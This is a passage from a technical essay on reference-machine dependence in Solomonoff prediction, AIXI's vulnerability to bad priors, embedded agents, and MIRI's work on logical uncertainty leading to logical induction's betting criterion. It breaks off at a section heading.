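Suppose translating programs between machines A and B takes 100 extra bits in either direction. The weight of a hypothesis on one machine can then be up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times its weight on the other. If switching machines raises one hypothesis's weight by this factor and lowers a rival's by the same factor, the odds between them change by a factor of 2²⁰⁰.

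This hardly matters in a long series of predictions. B gives every string at least 2^(−100) times the probability that A gives it, so under the logarithmic penalty, with logarithms to base 2, B's total penalty can exceed A's by at most 100, or 0.0001 per prediction over a million predictions. Evidence also outweighs the prior fairly quickly. If one hypothesis has a prior 2¹⁰⁰ times lower than another's, a hundred observations that are each twice as probable under it cancel the difference.

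Someone making a single decision may not get those hundred observations. If the probability of a disaster is 0.001 on machine A, it can be practically 0 or practically 1 on machine B, and nothing in the theory favours either machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) therefore concludes that the theory gives no reason to expect another 0 after a run of zeros.

Hutter conceded that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. He replied that the translation between natural machines is reasonably short, and that a forecaster can put all existing scientific knowledge before the new data, which makes the sequence long. The second reply works well when that knowledge bears on the question. But if two hypotheses fit all of it equally well and differ only about a kind of machine that nobody has built, conditioning on it does not change their odds, which are still set by the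 choice of reference machine.

The first reply requires somebody to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to derive this from the machines themselves. He used the length of the translation from one machine to another to set the probability of moving between them, and looked for a stable distribution, but none exists.

In *Algorithmic Probability*, a later account of his theory, Solomonoff described its subjectivity as a desirable feature. This seems the better defence, though it gives up Hutter's claim of uniqueness. Sterkenburg makes the concession precise with a theorem that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of positive weights for the hypotheses. Someone who likes complicated explanations can therefore find a machine on which their preferred ones have short programs, as long as they give every hypothesis some weight. Sterkenburg also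 doubts that simplicity contributes anything here, because the error bounds come from dominance, a property of every such set of weights.

This comes close to de Finetti's position, but adds the requirement that a reasoner not rule out any computable hypothesis. As a result, if two universal priors give nonzero probability to the same events, each assigns probability 1 to their predictions converging.

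Neth argues that even this agreement is in doubt for reasoners that could exist. They have to use computable approximations, and by Putnam's argument each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can exclude different sequences, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee that they converge. An advocate therefore can't combine an appeal to long-run agreement, in reply to the complaint about reference machines, with an appeal to approximations, in reply to the complaint about computability, because the approximations may not agree in the long run. Neth does not show that the approximations people would actually use diverge.

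### AIXI and bad priors

In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's reasoner to one that acts. His agent, AIXI, sends an action to its environment at each step and receives an observation and a reward. It follows the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where ν runs over all computable environments (and some that a computer can only approximate from below), and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν, with later rewards counting for less. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed this same sum as a measure of any policy's intelligence. AIXI then has the highest possible intelligence by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI as optimal in this sense: other agents may do better in particular environments, but none has a higher average under the prior.

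A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Jan Leike and Hutter used this difference in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) to construct priors that make AIXI perform very badly.

The most damaging is the dogmatic prior. Pick any computable policy π, for instance "do nothing", and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. Now use the prior

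½ν + (ε/2)ξ

which is still universal, because it gives every environment on the list a positive weight. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their odds of 1 to ε. If rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, departing from π has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01, that is 0.0099. AIXI will therefore do nothing for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, and it will never discover that the threat was empty.

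In a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. They build a machine whose programs all begin with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Averaged over all possible scramblings, every action has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

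These constructions undermine the two main claims that AIXI is optimal. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy there are environments that reward it and penalize other policies. The second is that AIXI is maximally intelligent on the Legg–Hutter measure. An AIXI that uses one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a measure with a suitably chosen machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure subjective because its ranking of policies depends on a choice of machine that the theory leaves open. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

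A limit on translation length may not exclude dogmatic machines, though Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, and arguably nobody would choose one in good faith. With ε = 0.01, running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only 7 extra bits. Translation in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. The limit also has to be measured from a reference machine that people already accept.

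The other remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and recommends additions such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Exploration helps where mistakes do little harm, but some environments contain traps that an agent can't leave, and the agent has to rely on its prior to avoid them. Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent with a guarantee of eventual success has to take actions that it considers very likely to have extremely bad results.

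### Missing probability as ignorance

Some programs print a few bits and then stop, or run forever without printing more. They contribute to the probability of the bits they have printed but not to the probability of any next bit, so M's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. De Finetti would call these credences incoherent. One repair is to rescale them so that they add up to 1. Another is to treat the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent could mean death.

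In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of distributing the missing probability, and can judge each policy by its worst expected result over the set.

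Their example has two buttons. The first always pays 1. The second pays 2, but each time the agent presses it, there is a probability of one half that the hypothesis makes no further predictions. Payments count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. The first button is worth 1 in total. If silence means death, always pressing the second is worth 2/3, so the agent should prefer the first. If silence means ignorance and no reward can be lower than 1, the agent has to assume a reward of 1 at every later step, and the second button is worth 4/3. The prior and the payments are the same, but the decision is the opposite. (If a reward of 0 is possible, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation pays the same as death.)

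Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Jaynes and de Finetti both required a single exact probability, and Wyeth and Hutter's proposal drops that requirement only where programs stop producing output. The weights of all the other hypotheses still depend on the reference machine.

### Agents inside the world they model

Solomonoff's reasoner and AIXI are both outside the world they are learning about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons but can't be rewritten by anything in it. A real machine is part of the world, and heat or a faulty chip can change how it reasons. AIXI can't represent this correctly because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of those environments contains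 AIXI.

Soares and Fallenstein made this a research problem under the name naturalized induction. Any program can be a possible world if the reasoner is separate from the world, but if the world computes the reasoner, only programs that contain the reasoner's algorithm are possible worlds. This restriction requires a definition of what it means for a program to contain a given algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein then asked what should replace the simplicity prior over this smaller set, and how to score an agent in it. Program length alone may not be enough, because a short program could generate an enormous universe with the agent somewhere inside, and it is unclear whether the bits needed to locate the agent should count against that hypothesis.

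Researchers who asked this question had already accepted much of Solomonoff's answer. They assumed that simpler worlds are more probable and looked for the right form of that rule, so any form they found would still leave the problem of choosing a reference machine.

The most direct approach is to let AIXI predict its own actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and study it in a world where each reward bit copies the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards falls to zero. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this problem for deterministic worlds. These action sequences are not computable, and the agent might never choose them, so it remains open how badly joint AIXI would do in practice.

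In 2015, MIRI's researchers had taken another approach, giving both the agent and its possible worlds access to a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it answers at random where either definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Such an agent can appear in its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent, but it is seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation. A reasoner that runs on part of its world has limited time, and can be unsure even of what its own hypotheses imply.

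## Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, 1950 to 2016

A reasoner can know every relevant fact about the world and still not know what those facts imply, most clearly in pure mathematics. Yuan (2016) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people asked for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi will give each possible digit a credence of about 1/10. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Yudkowsky was willing to bet that pi's ten trillionth decimal digit wasn't a 4.

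He would have won, because the digit is 5. Alexander Yee and Shigeru Kondo finished computing pi to that point on 16 October 2011. They report in *Round 2... 10 Trillion Digits of Pi* that the main computation took 371 days on Kondo's desktop computer, including about 180 days lost to hardware failures. Gizmodo's *Epic pi quest sets 10 trillion digit record* also gives the digit as 5.

Before 2011, a credence of 1/10 in each digit looks like the obvious choice. The rules of probability forbid it.

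### Why a coherent reasoner already knows the digit

If one statement implies another, a coherent reasoner is at least as confident of the second as of the first. Let F be the statement that the ten trillionth digit of pi is 5. F is a theorem of arithmetic, so it follows from the axioms whatever else one assumes, and in particular "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Hence

P(F) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1

and every other digit gets a credence of 0. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give this argument for the 87,653rd digit. They also describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire to separate two ways of being uncertain. Someone who knows the program may not know the output because a coin toss that they didn't see determined the input. No amount of thought will tell them how the coin landed. But they may also know the input and simply not have worked out what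 the program does with it. In that case thinking is all they need, and probability theory treats them as if they had already finished.

The problem is practical. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of a program choosing between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular set of data. It could find out which is faster by running both, but then there would be no reason left to choose. It therefore needs a sensible guess about which is faster without running both.

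As early as March 1999, Wei Dai posed a thought experiment to Yudkowsky about guessing a digit of pi. In a universe of twenty people, ten each have a different number from 0 to 9, and the other ten all have the 100!-th digit of pi as their number. A person who sees only their own number has to guess the digit. Wei Dai asked whether they should guess their own number, and what principles of reasoning under computational limits would justify this. In an email reply, *Re*, Yudkowsky (1999) counted eleven people with the right digit and nine with a wrong one.

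The count is correct, but it doesn't determine what credence a person should have after looking at their number. They get 11/20 only if they started with a credence of 1/10 in each digit. Someone who started with 1/2 in 7, divided the rest evenly, and then saw a 3 would have a credence of 11/28, or about 0.39, in 3. A coherent reasoner would have started with a credence of 1 in a single digit and learned nothing from the number. The answer of 11/20 therefore depends on a starting credence of the kind that Wei Dai was asking how to justify.

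### A bookie who knows some mathematics

Someone with a credence of 1/10 in each possible value of the digit will accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 5. A bookie who knows from Yee and Kondo's page that it is 5 can buy the ticket and make 90 cents.

The bets on the digit of pi are a Dutch book because the digit could not have been different, so the bookie wins in every possible case. Being better informed is not enough for a Dutch book. If a prize is in one of three boxes and the bookie has peeked, the bookie also wins every time, but would have lost the same bets if the prize had been in another box.

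The bookie can guarantee a profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a mathematician gives two conjectures, A and B, a credence of 0.5 each and considers them unrelated, which makes the credence in "A and B" 0.25. The bookie, who has proved that A implies B, buys a $1 ticket on "A is false" for 50 cents and a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 25 cents. Exactly one of the tickets must pay, so the mathematician takes in 75 cents and pays out a dollar. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookie needs only one logical fact that the bettor lacks. If de Finetti's test is taken literally, everyone who doesn't know all of mathematics fails it.

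Jaynes's requirements do no better, because two of them conflict here. The robot knows as much about 4 as about 5, and equal states of knowledge should get equal plausibilities, which gives 1/10. But Jaynes's derivation of the rules also gives logically equivalent statements the same plausibility, and within arithmetic F is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 1. A defender can reasonably reply that the robot only has to treat statements alike once it has noticed that they are equivalent. However, the derivation then no longer determines what the robot should believe about the relations it hasn't noticed, which are the ones it needs help with.

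### The problem before MIRI

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the difficulty to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950. In 1967, Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker versions of both coherence and the Dutch book test.

Savage and Hacking raised the problem most clearly from inside the subjectivist tradition. Savage was pointing out a defect in his own theory, and Hacking was trying to make that theory more realistic. They asked what consistency can reasonably demand of someone who has only so much time, and they didn't need to assume that one credence in a digit of pi was the right one. (Savage did think that a digit one knows nothing about should get about 1/10.)

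Daniel Garber came to the problem in 1983 from the philosophy of science. When Einstein's theory explained a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't, astronomers had known about the shift for decades, yet physicists counted it strongly in Einstein's favour. Bayes's theorem seems to give it no weight. If evidence E is already known, P(E) is 1, so for a hypothesis H, P(E | H) is also 1 and P(H | E) equals P(H). Garber suggested that people became more confident in Einstein's theory because they discovered that it logically implies the old observation. A logically omniscient reasoner can't make such a discovery. Eells later found flaws in Garber's solution and in Hacking's.

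In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman asked instead what it means for probabilities over all the sentences of a formal language to be coherent. He extended the usual rules of probability so that theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and the probability of φ is the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". Such an assignment describes a reasoner who has already worked out everything the axioms imply. Given the axioms of arithmetic, it has values strictly between 0 and 1 only for sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute.

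MIRI's researchers began with Gaifman's question. They first looked for a good coherent assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements, and then for a program whose credences would approach that assignment as it ran.

### Random theories and least biased ones

Abram Demski first considered using Solomonoff's universal prior, conditioned on accepted sentences encoded as bit strings. As he explains in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), the prior does not distinguish these sentences from any other bits, so it does not account for their logical consequences and even leaves some probability for the negation of a sentence that the reasoner has accepted.

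Demski therefore enforced logical consistency during sampling. His procedure picks sentences at random, with a probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ) for a sentence of length ℓ, and skips any that contradicts the earlier choices. Continuing indefinitely produces a random consistent theory, and the prior probability of a sentence is the chance that this theory makes it true. No program can detect every contradiction, but a program can search for contradictions, estimate the probabilities, and repeat this with more time, so that its estimates approach the prior.

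Demski took from Solomonoff the idea that a correct prior favours short descriptions. Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of reference machine, and Demski's has a similar difficulty with the choice of language, because the length of a sentence depends on the language.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, asked more generally how probable all other sentences are, given the probabilities of some. They wanted a prior that can learn general laws, so they combined two conditions.

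The first condition, from Gaifman, requires the probability that every number has some property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. De Finetti's fair lottery over the whole numbers violates this condition because the probability that none of the first n tickets wins is 1 for every n, but the probability that no ticket wins is 0. Hutter and colleagues acknowledge the view that such conditions lack a philosophical justification because all real experience is finite, but they answer that the condition helps people find good priors.

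The second condition, which they name after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, allows probability 0 only for what is impossible. They weaken it because some sentences are true only in worlds that contain objects the language can't name, and Gaifman's condition gives those sentences probability 0.

Together the conditions guarantee learning. Let U be a true general law and Eₙ the statement that its first n instances hold. U implies Eₙ, so

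P(U | Eₙ) = P(U) / P(Eₙ)

By Gaifman's condition P(Eₙ) falls towards P(U), and by Cournot's P(U) isn't 0, so the ratio rises to 1.

Many priors meet both conditions. To select one, Hutter and colleagues choose the assignment that fits the given probabilities and departs as little as possible from a starting prior, measured by relative entropy. They call the result the least dogmatic or biased. The method is closely related to maximum entropy, so it followed Jaynes more closely than any other early proposal.

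### What Sawin and Demski proved

At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski found that no computer can have a prior like this, or even approach one in the limit. MIRI released the proof in December 2014 (*New report*, 2014).

A universal statement, or Π₁ statement, says that every number passes some test that a computer can carry out, for instance that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π₂ statement says that for every number there is another one that passes a test, for instance that beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2. Sawin and Demski proved a result about programs whose credences change as they compute. If a program's credences settle down, become consistent with simple logical relations, and approach 1 for every true Π₁ statement as examples accumulate, then its credences in some true Π₂ statements must end up arbitrarily low.

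A sentence about the program's own credences shows why. One can use Gödel's methods to write a sentence G that reads, "For every k, at some stage after the k-th, the program's credence in G is below 1/k."

1. Suppose that the credence in G settles at some value above 0. Then there is a k such that after stage k the credence is never below 1/k.
2. This last claim is a true universal statement, so the program's credence in it approaches 1.
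3. The claim contradicts G, so the credence in G must approach 0. That contradicts the supposition.
4. The credence in G therefore approaches 0. But in that case G is true.

A prior learns a universal law if the law's probability approaches 1 as more instances are observed. Any prior that learns every true universal law and that a program can approximate must give some true sentence a probability of 0. The prior of Hutter and colleagues learns every such law and gives no true sentence a probability of 0, so no program can approximate it. A program can approximate Demski's prior, which gives every sentence that can't be refuted a probability above 0. Demski's prior must therefore fail to learn some true universal law.

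The theorem was a more serious problem for the search for a correct prior than the uncomputability of Solomonoff's prior, even though G is a contrived sentence that mathematicians don't need. A program can approach Solomonoff's prior from below, so that prior can still serve as an ideal for real machines. For mathematics, two properties that both seemed to be part of the ideal turned out to be incompatible in any prior that a machine could approach.

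### Credences about one's own credences

Sentences like G are a problem for any reasoner that thinks about itself. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proved that a coherent probability assignment can nevertheless describe itself almost perfectly. Whenever such an assignment gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies strictly between a and b.

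Let L be the sentence "the credence in L is below one half". If the reasoner's credence in L were 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that this credence was below one half, and so would be certain of L, which is a contradiction. If the credence were 0.8, the reasoner would be certain that L was false, which is also a contradiction. The only remaining value is 0.5. The reasoner avoids the paradox at this value because it never becomes certain that its credence is exactly 0.5, although it is certain that its credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around one half.

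This work drew little on the search for a correct prior. The theorem shows that at least one suitable probability assignment exists, but it does not single one out. Because the assignment is coherent, a reasoner who uses it is still logically omniscient.

### The best possible prior

Another MIRI workshop, in December 2013, returned to the choice of prior. According to Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a main goal was to find "the best possible prior", or at least some properties it should have. The participants imagined a mathematician who considers only a finite set of sentences, and whose credences must respect only equivalences with a proof within the set. They wanted a prior that a computer could calculate and quickly update, and that would approach a limit as the set grew, regardless of the order in which sentences were added. They also wanted a sentence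 of length ℓ to have a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ) unless coherence rules it out, and a mathematician who learns that 90% of a series of statements are true to have a credence of about 0.9 in each, unless logic requires a different value.

Christiano noticed that Demski's prior fails this last test. A version of Hahn's example with a hundred statements instead of 10¹⁰⁰ shows why. The statements are logically unrelated, and the mathematician learns that exactly ninety are true. Demski's procedure in effect tosses a fair coin for each statement it reaches. After about twenty statements it has made ten of them false, so it has to make all the others true. It tends to reach statements with short descriptions first, so their probability stays close to one half, instead of the nine-tenths that a random order would give every statement. The prior therefore makes easily described cases the likely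 exceptions to any statistical trend.

A comment on *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* defends priors that favour simple patterns. A robot that has checked some of the statements should look for patterns in the results, and it has no reason to give the unchecked statements equal credence, since they may fit different patterns. This is right for a robot that knows which statements it checked. But Hahn's mathematician knows only the total, so Jaynes's requirement that equal states of knowledge get equal probabilities favours 0.9 for every statement.

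Several ideas for a repair came out of the workshop, but Hahn considered none of them a complete proposal. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent credences that maximise a version of entropy that gives shorter sentences more weight. Hahn thought it more promising to change what the mathematician learns, from "90% of these statements are true" to "a statement drawn at random, with short ones more likely, is true with probability 90%". This would require a language that can express the weights of its own sentences.

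*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes another prior, the one that would get the best logarithmic score if an adversary chose which consistent possibility was true. Williamson defends maximum entropy with much the same reasoning. The post rates this prior below Demski's.

In 2014, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant changed Demski's procedure to sample programs that print sentences, rather than the sentences themselves. A short program can print an infinite list of axioms, so whole theories get a reasonable weight. Garrabrant described the new version in a series of posts, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015).

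*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version learns badly. A program that makes predictions about a series of statements can be eliminated each time the reasoner finds out whether one is true. A program whose first output about the series concerns the very next statement has not been tested in this way. Many of these untested programs survive, and they can outweigh the ones that have predicted correctly so far. The post leaves open whether a few kinds of program might rescue the prior, but calls this unlikely, and says that a similar argument probably works against the original version.

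### Giving up some omniscience

Christiano's 2014 report on non-omniscient reasoning relaxed the coherence requirement, as Hacking had. The reasoner doesn't have to be as confident of B as of A until it has proved that A implies B. So it can give each possible value of the ten trillionth digit of pi a credence of 1/10, and it only has to revise these credences when its reasoning includes the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves the main question open, because the reasoner still needs credences before it has a proof.

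Manfred tried to answer that question with Jaynes's rules. An addition example in the discussion of Manfred's posts shows where those rules have to be relaxed. A robot is certain that 298 = 298 and that adding 1 to both sides of a true equation gives another true equation. After 587 such steps, it must be certain that 298 + 587 = 885. If it isn't, at some step it must have stopped applying a rule it accepts.

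Manfred wanted the robot to search for proofs up to a limit, apply Jaynes's rules to whatever it has proved, and treat the remaining possibilities as equally probable. In his example, the robot assigns probabilities to the last digit of an enormous prime. Once it has proved that the number is odd, each of the five odd digits gets 1/5. If it then proves that no large prime ends in 5, the other four get 1/4 each, and if it finishes the computation, the correct digit gets 1.

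Most people would give these numbers. But they depend on the limit and on the order in which the robot looks for proofs, so the axioms it accepts no longer determine its credences. One can restore Jaynes's principle by counting the proofs found so far as part of the robot's information. Robots that have proved the same things should then agree, but somebody still has to decide what a robot should try to prove first.

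Another drawback of conditioning on each new proof, according to *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, is that a person who chooses which implications to prove can push a reasoner's credence in a statement as far up or down as they like, even though every proof is correct and some of the implications are trivial. Suppose a reasoner gives a statement φ and several unrelated statements a credence of 0.5 each. A proof that φ implies the first of them rules out the case in which φ is true and the other statement is false, so the credence in φ drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Proofs that φ implies the second and third lower it to 1/5 and then 1/9. As a real example, the post suggests that people may trust the axiom of choice less after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one ball can be divided into pieces that form two balls of the same size as the original.

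### Judging a reasoner by its sequences

In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein made the problem part of MIRI's research agenda with *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*. Its abstract, quoted in MIRI's *New report*, describes a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. The abstract also says that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning exists, although most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

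That year Garrabrant proposed a new criterion for success. The introduction to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* observes that earlier approaches all kept some form of logical omniscience, because an omniscient system is predictable enough to prove theorems about. One can also prove theorems about a program that runs forever, but any program that searches through all proofs will eventually answer every question that has a proof correctly, so its performance on a single question reveals very little. Garrabrant therefore made the questions harder as the program gets more time. For the digits of pi, the test is whether the program's credence that the n-th digit has a particular value, measured before the program can compute that digit, approaches 1/10 as n grows.

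His main example was the Benford test, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*. It uses Donald Knuth's arrow notation for very large numbers:

- 3↑3 is 3³, or 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it.

Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. But the number is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, under which the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 0.301 for d = 1. The law holds here because the logarithms of successive powers rise in equal steps of log₁₀ 3. This step is irrational, so the fractional parts of the logarithms spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a power begins with 1 whenever its fractional part is below log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.301. For someone without time to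 do the calculation, 0.301 is the only reasonable credence that 3↑↑↑3 begins with a 1.

A program passes the test if its credences that 3↑↑↑3, 3↑↑↑↑3 and so on begin with the digit 1 approach log₁₀ 2, while it works under a time limit far too short for computing the digits. (Nobody has proved that this sequence obeys Benford's law, but any sequence that grows fast enough and does obey it would work.) A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the program, so the paper generalises the test. In the general version, the program has to find the frequency p for itself, given any sequence of statements that are true with frequency p and from which no fast program can pick out a part with a noticeably different frequency.

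The paper's algorithm assigns a probability to a new statement by looking for a class of similar statements, among the classes that short programs can define. Within a class, it counts how many of the statements it has had time to settle were true. It then searches for subclasses in which that frequency differs, and bases its credence on a simple class in which it finds none. A frequentist with an unfamiliar coin faces the same problem of deciding which tosses count as the same kind. The algorithm decides using simplicity and a test for randomness. This may be the best general answer anyone has given, but it makes the algorithm far too slow to use.

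The paper describes Cox's theorem as the most-cited work relating logic to probability. The paper's algorithm is not designed to satisfy the rules Cox derived, even in the limit.

### Two halves of a solution

By the middle of 2016 MIRI's researchers had separated good reasoning about mathematics into two abilities. The first is to notice logical relations between statements before proving the statements themselves. For example, well before a slow program finishes, a reasoner should recognise that "it outputs an odd number" and "it outputs an even number" exclude each other, and give them credences that add up to at most 1. A reasoner could approach coherence in the limit and still lack this ability, because it could give both claims a credence of 1 until the program finished, correct itself only then, and repeat the mistake with the next program. The second ability is to give a claim the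 frequency with which similar claims have been true, such as 10% for the claim that a digit of pi not yet computed is a 7.

Inductive coherence requires a reasoner's credences to start respecting certain logical patterns before too long, even if the individual proofs are enormous. It covers any series of pairs of sentences that provably exclude each other, and any series in which each sentence provably implies the next. Garrabrant showed that the modified Demski prior meets this standard, so the prior was useful even though it was weak at learning.

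The second method treats the problem as forecasting. A program uses the results of small computations to predict those of larger ones, which may take arbitrarily long to arrive. This is harder than ordinary forecasting because the program may have to make many related predictions before it learns whether the first was right. MIRI's researchers showed that in this setting even the best possible forecaster's average regret, the amount by which it does worse than it could have done, may not shrink to zero. Their algorithm therefore judges forecasters on predictions that are far apart and don't depend on each other. Its forecasts eventually become as good as the best possible ones, but the only guarantee on how long this takes is very weak.

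The two methods had almost nothing in common. One started from a prior over consistent theories, and the other from a record of successes and failures. MIRI reported that neither seemed to help with the other's task and that the two looked hard to reconcile. Neither started from bets, although Hacking had proposed a weaker Dutch book test in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues used such a test to combine the two abilities in September 2016.

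## Logical induction: a betting test for reasoners with limited computation

Taken literally, de Finetti's test fails anyone who doesn't know all of mathematics. In September 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues kept the idea of the test but made it possible to pass. In their version, bookies have to find bets with limited computation, and the reasoner fails only if a bookie can win without limit while risking a limited amount. They proved that a computer program can pass this test, and that any program that passes has both of the abilities that MIRI's researchers had been unable to combine.

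### The market and the criterion

Logical induction treats each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in the sentence on a given day is the price at which it will both buy and sell the share.

A slow process outputs more theorems each day. By day n, for instance, it might have output every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees these theorems and has to set prices for every other statement.

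The bookies are programs, which the paper calls traders. Each day a trader outputs a strategy specifying how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. A trader must run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes on day n can't exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n⁵.

To say whether a trader is winning, one has to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. Call a world plausible on day n if it makes every sentence either true or false, respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and makes all the theorems emitted so far true. A world in which the ten trillionth digit of pi is 4 stays plausible until the process has emitted enough theorems to exclude it. In a plausible world W, the trader's holdings on day n are worth

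V(n, W) = cash + Σ s(φ) × W(φ)

where s(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader owns (negative if it has sold more than it bought), and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise. The trader starts with no cash and no shares. It exploits the prices if both of these conditions hold:

- For some amount b, V(n, W) is at least −b on every day n and in every world W that is plausible on that day.
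- No amount is so large that V(n, W) never exceeds it.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the process emits this theorem, the trader might lose everything it has spent. From then on, every share it owns is worth $1 in every plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents each day. The trader exploits the prices because its gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

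The definition values shares by what they are worth in each plausible world, rather than paying out only when the process proves a sentence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only on proof, prices would measure whether a sentence is provable. Shares of φ and of its negation would both be worthless if the axioms settled neither. Under the actual definition, their prices have to approach a total of $1, because exactly one of the two is true in each plausible world. A trader can even profit from sentences that the process never settles. Suppose it pays $5 for ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents. If the process later proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

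### Overpriced digits of pi

Suppose each sentence in a sequence says that a different digit of pi is a 7. Suppose also that these digits are too far out for any efficient program to predict, and that a tenth of the sentences are true. If the reasoner prices each sentence at 0.2, a trader that sells one share in each of a hundred sentences takes in $20 and pays out about $10.

This is not yet enough to exploit the prices, because the trader may have to wait a long time for the answers. Suppose the process settles the nth sentence on day 2ⁿ. A trader that sells one share of the nth sentence on day n will have sold 1,000 shares by day 1,000, but the process will have settled only nine of those sentences. In some plausible world the other 991 digits are all 7s, and the trader loses 80 cents on each, about $793 in all. This possible loss keeps growing, so the first condition fails.

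The trader can avoid this by selling one share and waiting until the process settles that sentence before selling a share of the current day's sentence. It can lose at most 80 cents on the open share, on top of its losses on settled ones. If the first three digits are all 7s, for example, it is down $2.40. But only a tenth of the digits are 7s in the long run, so its net loss on settled shares can never exceed some fixed amount, while its gains grow without limit. The reasoner therefore can't keep charging 0.2. Nor can it keep charging 0.05, because a trader could profit in the same way by buying shares, and the prices have to approach 0.1.

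The digits on which this trader sells must also be 7s a tenth of the time. The theorem therefore assumes that the frequency is the same in every infinite subset of the sentences that can be picked out efficiently, even with the use of the prices. It doesn't prove that pi's digits meet this condition. Yuan pointed out in 2016 that nobody had proved even the weaker claim that pi is normal, which implies that all ten digits are equally common in it.

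The example also shows how long a trader may have to wait to make much money. This one earns 10 cents a sale, so it needs about ten sales to earn its first dollar. It makes its first four sales on days 1, 2, 4 and 16, its fifth on day 65,536 and its sixth on day 2^65,536.

### Building a logical inductor

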